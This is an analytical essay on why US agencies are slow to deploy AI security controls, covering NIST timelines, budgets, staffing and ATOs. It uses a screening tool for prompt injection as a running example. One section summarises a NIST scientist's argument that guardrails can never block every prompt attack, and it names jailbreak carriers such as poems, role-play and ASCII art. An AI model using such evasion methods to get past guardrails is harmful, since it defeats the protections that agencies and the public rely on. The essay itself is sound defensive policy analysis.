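Accepting another agency's test result can save weeks of assessment, but much of the work comes before testing. NIST first has to write the text of a new AI control. The agency then writes its own policy, gets funding, buys a product, installs it, tests it and fixes any problems the test finds. If each step takes a typical amount of time, the whole process takes about five years when done in sequence, or about three if the agency works on its policy and budget while NIST is still drafting.

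### Seven steps for one new control

Suppose NIST's overlay for generative AI eventually recommends a tool that screens documents for hidden instructions before a model reads them, and the benefits agency wants one for its assistant. Nobody has published start-to-finish timings for a control like this, so the table uses figures from comparable federal work, in months.

| Step | Fast | Typical | Slow | Basis for the three figures |
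|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | 5 | 22 | 28 | The October incident practices, counted from the May workshop; the overlays, counted from the August 2025 concept paper to mid-2027 or to the end of 2027 |
| Internal policy | 2 | 9 | 21 | CISA's 60 days for new patching processes; OMB's deadline for updating AI policies; the date USDA now promises for the same work |
| Money | 0 | 15 | 21 | Money in hand; one budget cycle; one cycle plus six months without a full-year appropriation |
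| Purchase | 1 | 3 | 12 | Assumption; assumption; average time for recent encryption validations |
| Installation | 1 | 6 | 24 | Assumption; CISA's 180 days to start meeting its patching deadlines; OMB's two years for advanced logging |
| Assessment | 2 | 3 | 12 | VA's 60-day target for an ATO; FedRAMP's second 20x pilot; FedRAMP's final review in late 2024 |
| Correction | 1 | 2 | 7 | CISA's 14-day patching deadline, rounded up; Verizon's 43-day median for patching, rounded up; USDA's timetable after its inspection |
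| **Total** | **12** | **60** | **125** | |

Many of these figures are deadlines or targets, which agencies often miss, so the times in the typical column may be too short. The slow total combines the worst results from different agencies, so a single agency is very unlikely to match all of them.

The figure for funding time comes from the federal budget calendar. *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025) notes that the White House issued its cybersecurity priorities for the fiscal 2026 budget in July 2024. That fiscal year began about 15 months later, in October 2025. An agency that discovers a need in December, after budget requests have been submitted, may have to wait for the following cycle.

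Congress can add to the wait by funding agencies late. MeriTalk reported in spring 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security still had no full-year appropriation for the fiscal year that had begun the previous October. Stopgap funding generally keeps existing programs going but doesn't pay for new ones. The fiscal 2027 cycle also started slowly in the Senate. By July 30, the Senate Appropriations Committee had considered none of its bills, while the House committee had approved all 12 of its own, according to *House Republican 2027 Funding Bills Fall Far Short of What Is Needed* (Master, Duke and colleagues, 2026).

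The longer purchase time applies only if the screening tool uses encryption that NIST hasn't yet validated for government use. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the 30 most recent validations took an average of 348 days. An agency that bought a validated product under an existing contract would avoid that wait.

### Which step sets the total

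The last four steps have to run in order because the agency must buy a tool before installing it and install it before testing it. Together, these steps take 14 months at the typical pace. The first three steps can overlap, in which case the longest one determines when the agency can buy.

| How the agency proceeds | Total months | Longest step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step waits for the one before | 60 | Final text (22) |
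| Policy and budget request go ahead during drafting | 36 | Final text (22) |
| The agency works from SP 800-53 and doesn't wait for the overlay | 29 | Money (15) |
| The same, with money already available | 23 | Policy (9) |
| The agency only restricts the assistant's account | 6 | Assessment (3) |

The timeline in the last row is short because least privilege (AC-6) needs no new text, policy, budget request or purchase. An engineer could change the permissions in an afternoon, and most of the six months would go toward proving that the change works.

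The second row depends on NIST publishing drafts. A budget office can't request money for a tool without at least a rough description of it, and the generative AI overlay doesn't have a public draft yet.

OMB's rules allow less time than most of these routes take, so only an agency that starts early can realistically comply on time. Under an archived NIST compliance schedule, agencies are expected to bring existing systems into line with new NIST standards and guidelines within one year of publication. An agency that waited for the final text to start would need 38 months from that date, while one that had already settled its policy and funding would need 14 months and miss the deadline by two.

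The overlays may not give agencies a deadline. NIST plans to publish them as interagency reports, which under the archived schedule are mandatory only when OMB says so. If NIST put the same control into the SP 800-53 catalog instead, agencies would have a year to adopt the new material.

### Seven explanations and the cases without them

If something explains the delay, a case without it should have moved faster.

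| Suggested cause | A case without it | Did it move faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished standards | USDA's ATOs, required since at least 2014 | No. 73 of 82 AI uses went into operation without one |
| Overlapping duties | CMMC, with one department and one list of 110 requirements | No. About 2 percent of companies had certificates by August 2026 |
| Staff losses | OMB's logging order, due in 2023, before the cuts | No. Three of 23 agencies reached the top level |
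| Lack of money | Section 1513, at the department with the largest budget | Apparently not. It has no public framework after a year |
| Old systems | GenAI.mil, a new platform | Partly. The department certified the platform by launch, but how it approved the agents is unclear |
| Incomplete inventories | Veterans Affairs, which listed 215 high-impact uses | Probably. It answered the risk questions for 90 deployed uses and pulled back four |
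| Weak consequences | OMB's minimum practices, where the penalty was stopping the use | Partly. Agencies pulled back at least five uses but relabeled others |

Each "no" shows that delay can happen without that cause. The cause could still contribute to delay elsewhere, since these cases differ in many other ways. CMMC, for instance, had one set of rules but far too few assessors.

Encryption is another case where standards came before execution. NIST finalized its first standards for encryption that should resist quantum computers in August 2024. More than two years later, in October 2026, it issued a roadmap to help organizations plan how to put those standards into practice, according to Dille (2026) in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*.

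Old systems affect patching and logging more than they affect AI itself. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called the country's technical debt "overwhelming" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). The benefits agency's assistant may be new, but if it searches a 30-year-old claims database, someone also has to work out how to limit access inside that database.

### Staff and money at NIST and CISA

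NIST had lost more than 700 positions by January 2026. AIP puts the agency's loss at 17 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the federal civilian workforce. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which writes the security documents, lost about 89 people in a year, leaving 289. The laboratory's Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and then lost senior leaders, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

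These losses could well have slowed the overlays, since few people can write controls for AI agents. But NIST kept publishing other security documents, so nobody outside the agency can say how many months the losses added.

Some programs got faster with fewer people. FedRAMP cut its review time while losing 50 staff. NIST's backlog of encryption validations fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026. David Hawes, who manages the NIST program, said at a meeting of the agency's Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board that this progress came "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be much shorter if the staff had stayed, according to CyberScoop. That seems right, since a better process can make up for a smaller team for a while but would help a full team more.

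CISA's losses were deeper. MeriTalk reported that it had 2,389 staff for 3,732 positions in January 2026, and Andersen later told Congress that staffing had fallen further during a Homeland Security shutdown. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) describes the people who left as mainly senior career officials. If that's correct, the headcount understates the damage, because a new analyst can't immediately replace someone who has handled incidents for ten years.

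CISA has begun to rebuild. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs. In September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that they will go to core teams. In October, the agency set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). It was still led by an acting director who was nearing the time limit on his role, and there was no sign of a nominee (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*).

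The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would instead cut funding and positions. AFCEA puts the proposed total at $2.49 billion and 2,865 positions, 867 fewer positions than in fiscal 2026. Reported figures for the funding cut range from $361 million to $707 million. CyberScoop suggests that the documents may use different starting points, since Congress hadn't passed the department's 2026 appropriation when officials prepared the request.

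CISA's January headcount was already 476 below the proposed number of positions, so the request would mostly remove vacant positions. But CISA needs some of those positions to rebuild. Adding Mullin's 600 people to the January headcount would bring its staff to 2,989, more than the administration's request allows.

Nobody knows yet how much CISA's staffing cuts have slowed agencies' security work. In August, several members of Congress asked GAO to find out, writing that little is known about the effects or how CISA has replaced the lost knowledge (Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). CISA still issued its patching directive eight days after the June executive order. Its staff then have to help more than a hundred agencies and check their data, which is harder than issuing the directive.

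### Inventories and consequences

Incomplete inventories and weak consequences are better-supported explanations for the lag than the other five. An agency can't authorize an AI use it doesn't know about, and Young calls an inventory of connected devices a "necessary prerequisite" for detecting unauthorized activity on them. For ordinary computers, agencies must report at least 90 percent of government equipment through CISA's automated monitoring program. AI uses have no equivalent, so an agency that relies on staff to report their own projects, as USDA did, will probably miss some.

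The Veterans Affairs example supports this explanation only modestly, because a department that keeps a good list is probably better run in other ways too, and because Veterans Affairs reported its own results.

USDA's AI uses ran without ATOs for years, and nobody made the department turn them off. In 2019, GAO had already found that agencies had not carried out many earlier security recommendations. OMB had also cut its CyberStat meetings, where it reviews security with agency officials, from 24 agencies in fiscal 2016 to three in fiscal 2018. OMB can't use its budget powers against weak security it hasn't reviewed.

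Companies do seem to act faster when they face real consequences. The number of CMMC certificates nearly doubled between April and August 2026, when companies had good reason to expect that contracts would soon depend on them. But the growth started from a low base, and some companies may have been working toward certification for years. FedRAMP plans to revoke the certification of cloud companies that aren't following its new patching rules by March 7, 2027. This will be a clearer test because the penalty and the date are both fixed.

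When an agency decides which of its AI systems count as high-impact, as it does under OMB's rules, penalties tied to that label can discourage the agency from applying it. A penalty works better when it depends on something an outsider can check, such as whether an official signed an authorization to operate (ATO).

### Vassilev's argument that guardrails are never finished

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that the calculation so far should not have an end date. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), he argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack made through prompts. Guardrails are the filters, policies and other checks meant to stop an AI system from doing what its owner forbids.

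The paper builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that any finite, consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev treats a prompt as a string of text and a guardrail as a program that accepts a claim about a prompt only if it can check a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text.
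2. Take the claim "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The claim is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the guardrail could prove the claim for one of them. Someone could write a program that searches all prompts and proofs until it finds that case, then prints the prompt.
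4. The search program barely grows as *n* grows, because *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits and still prints the prompt, which contradicts the claim.
5. So the claim is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, and the guardrail can't prove it for any of them.

The last step of Vassilev's argument, which concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails, is the weakest. The proof shows that a guardrail can't determine how long a program has to be to print a certain prompt, but it can block the prompt without determining that. A guardrail that refused everything would let no attack through, though it would also be useless. To support the conclusion, the proof would need to show that a *useful* guardrail must let some attacks through.

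The argument also assumes that attacks arrive as text, that the guardrails are computer programs, and that the system contains something it must not reveal. The first version assumes prompts of unlimited length. Real models limit prompt length, so Vassilev gives a second version for finite prompts and points out that there are far too many of them for anyone to test.

The practical case is stronger than the proof based on Gödel. Human language is ambiguous, and attackers have hidden requests in poems, role-play and pictures made of keyboard characters. Vassilev also cites research in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This evidence is enough for an agency to conclude that the filters it built last year won't stop new attacks next year.

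NIST drew three recommendations from the paper in June 2026. Organizations should have people constantly look for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack works. The aim is to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. NIST concedes that this may also be expensive for defenders but gives no figure.

The argument is weaker against limits on what the assistant's account can open, which is a good reason to restrict the account before buying a screening tool.

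### The running budget

If Vassilev is right, the agency will have the first working version of the screening tool at the end of its 60 months and will then have to keep testing and correcting it. At the typical pace, one round of assessment and correction takes five months, so the agency could complete about two rounds a year, while an attacker can try a new prompt every day. The agency would need a faster routine for small updates, with full assessments reserved for larger changes.

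OMB's Circular A-130 already gives agencies a procedure called "ongoing authorization", in which an official reconsiders a system's risk on a set schedule or when something changes. To carry this out, agencies mostly need money and people.

CISA's cost-sharing makes it harder for agencies to budget. When its monitoring program buys a tool for a large agency, it pays for the license and maintenance in the first year and only maintenance in the second, according to Young's guidance for fiscal 2025. The agency pays the rest. Since a budget cycle takes about 15 months and the free license lasts 12, the agency has to request money for the second license about three months before the first one starts, when it hasn't yet tried the tool. If it waits to see whether the tool works, it could have a gap in protection.

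### S2i2's eighteen months

*From Frontier Models to Frontline Networks* (May 2026), by the federal technology contractor S2i2, concludes that the frameworks are converging and that the execution gap "is what the next eighteen months will test". That period runs to November 2027.

S2i2 sells help with execution, so it has an interest in this forecast that execution will be the problem. In the same post, the firm argues that agencies need engineering teams who can add AI risks to existing security plans and monitoring, and says it has built its practice on that work.

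S2i2's reasoning is still sound. It expects most AI features to become parts of systems that already have an ATO, so agencies will have to add risks such as hidden instructions and excessive permissions to their existing plans. This would be true of the benefits agency's assistant. The post is also right that a separate process for AI would create trouble with auditors.

The forecast is too vague to be proven wrong because S2i2 doesn't define what passing the test would look like. The time calculation suggests that if NIST finishes the relevant overlay in mid-2027, an agency that has prepared its policy and budget in advance will be installing its screening tool in November 2027, with assessment still months away. An agency that restricts its assistant's account now could have a tested result by June 2027.

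So November 2027 will be too early to judge controls that depend on new NIST text or new funding, but late enough to judge the rest. USDA would be a good agency to check, because by then officials will have had about 18 months since the inspection to authorize the 73 uses or shut them down.

### Is some of the delay prudent?

Acting early can waste money. Some agencies paid for log storage that OMB no longer requires, and some defense contractors paid for outside assessments that the department then suspended. A screening tool bought today might not match the overlay that NIST eventually publishes.

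Acting quickly can also cause damage. NIST warns that patches and other software changes can introduce new risks and impair operations if organizations manage them badly. For example, a hastily installed filter could block letters from claimants who write unusually, and some might lose benefits.

These are good reasons to wait before signing a long contract or making a change that is hard to reverse. They don't apply to restricting an account, since an administrator can restore the old permissions in minutes. They also don't justify a missing ATO, because the process for granting one has been settled for years. In the typical 60-month sequence, the 22 months of drafting are the easiest to defend for these reasons, while the 15 months of waiting for money don't make the control any safer.

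### Is part of the gap poor measurement?

Agencies have probably done more than the public record shows. Some of the blanks in OMB's AI inventory, and some of the reviews that USDA hasn't proven it did, may reflect missing paperwork rather than missing work. Even counts of ordinary computers are uncertain. In fiscal 2025, CISA was due to compare agencies' own counts of machines running threat-detection software with automated counts, to make the automated counts more accurate.

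Better records would therefore close some of the gap without new safeguards. This would be real progress, since officials can't rely on a test that nobody wrote down. Better records would also help settle the argument about causes. If agencies published the date they finished each step, Congress could see whether money, staff or policy was holding them up.

But poor measurement can hide failures as well as successes. USDA's compliance plan and defense contractors' record self-assessment scores both looked better than the evidence supported. Poor measurement also can't explain the results of OMB's logging order, because GAO checked agencies against levels that OMB had defined two years earlier.
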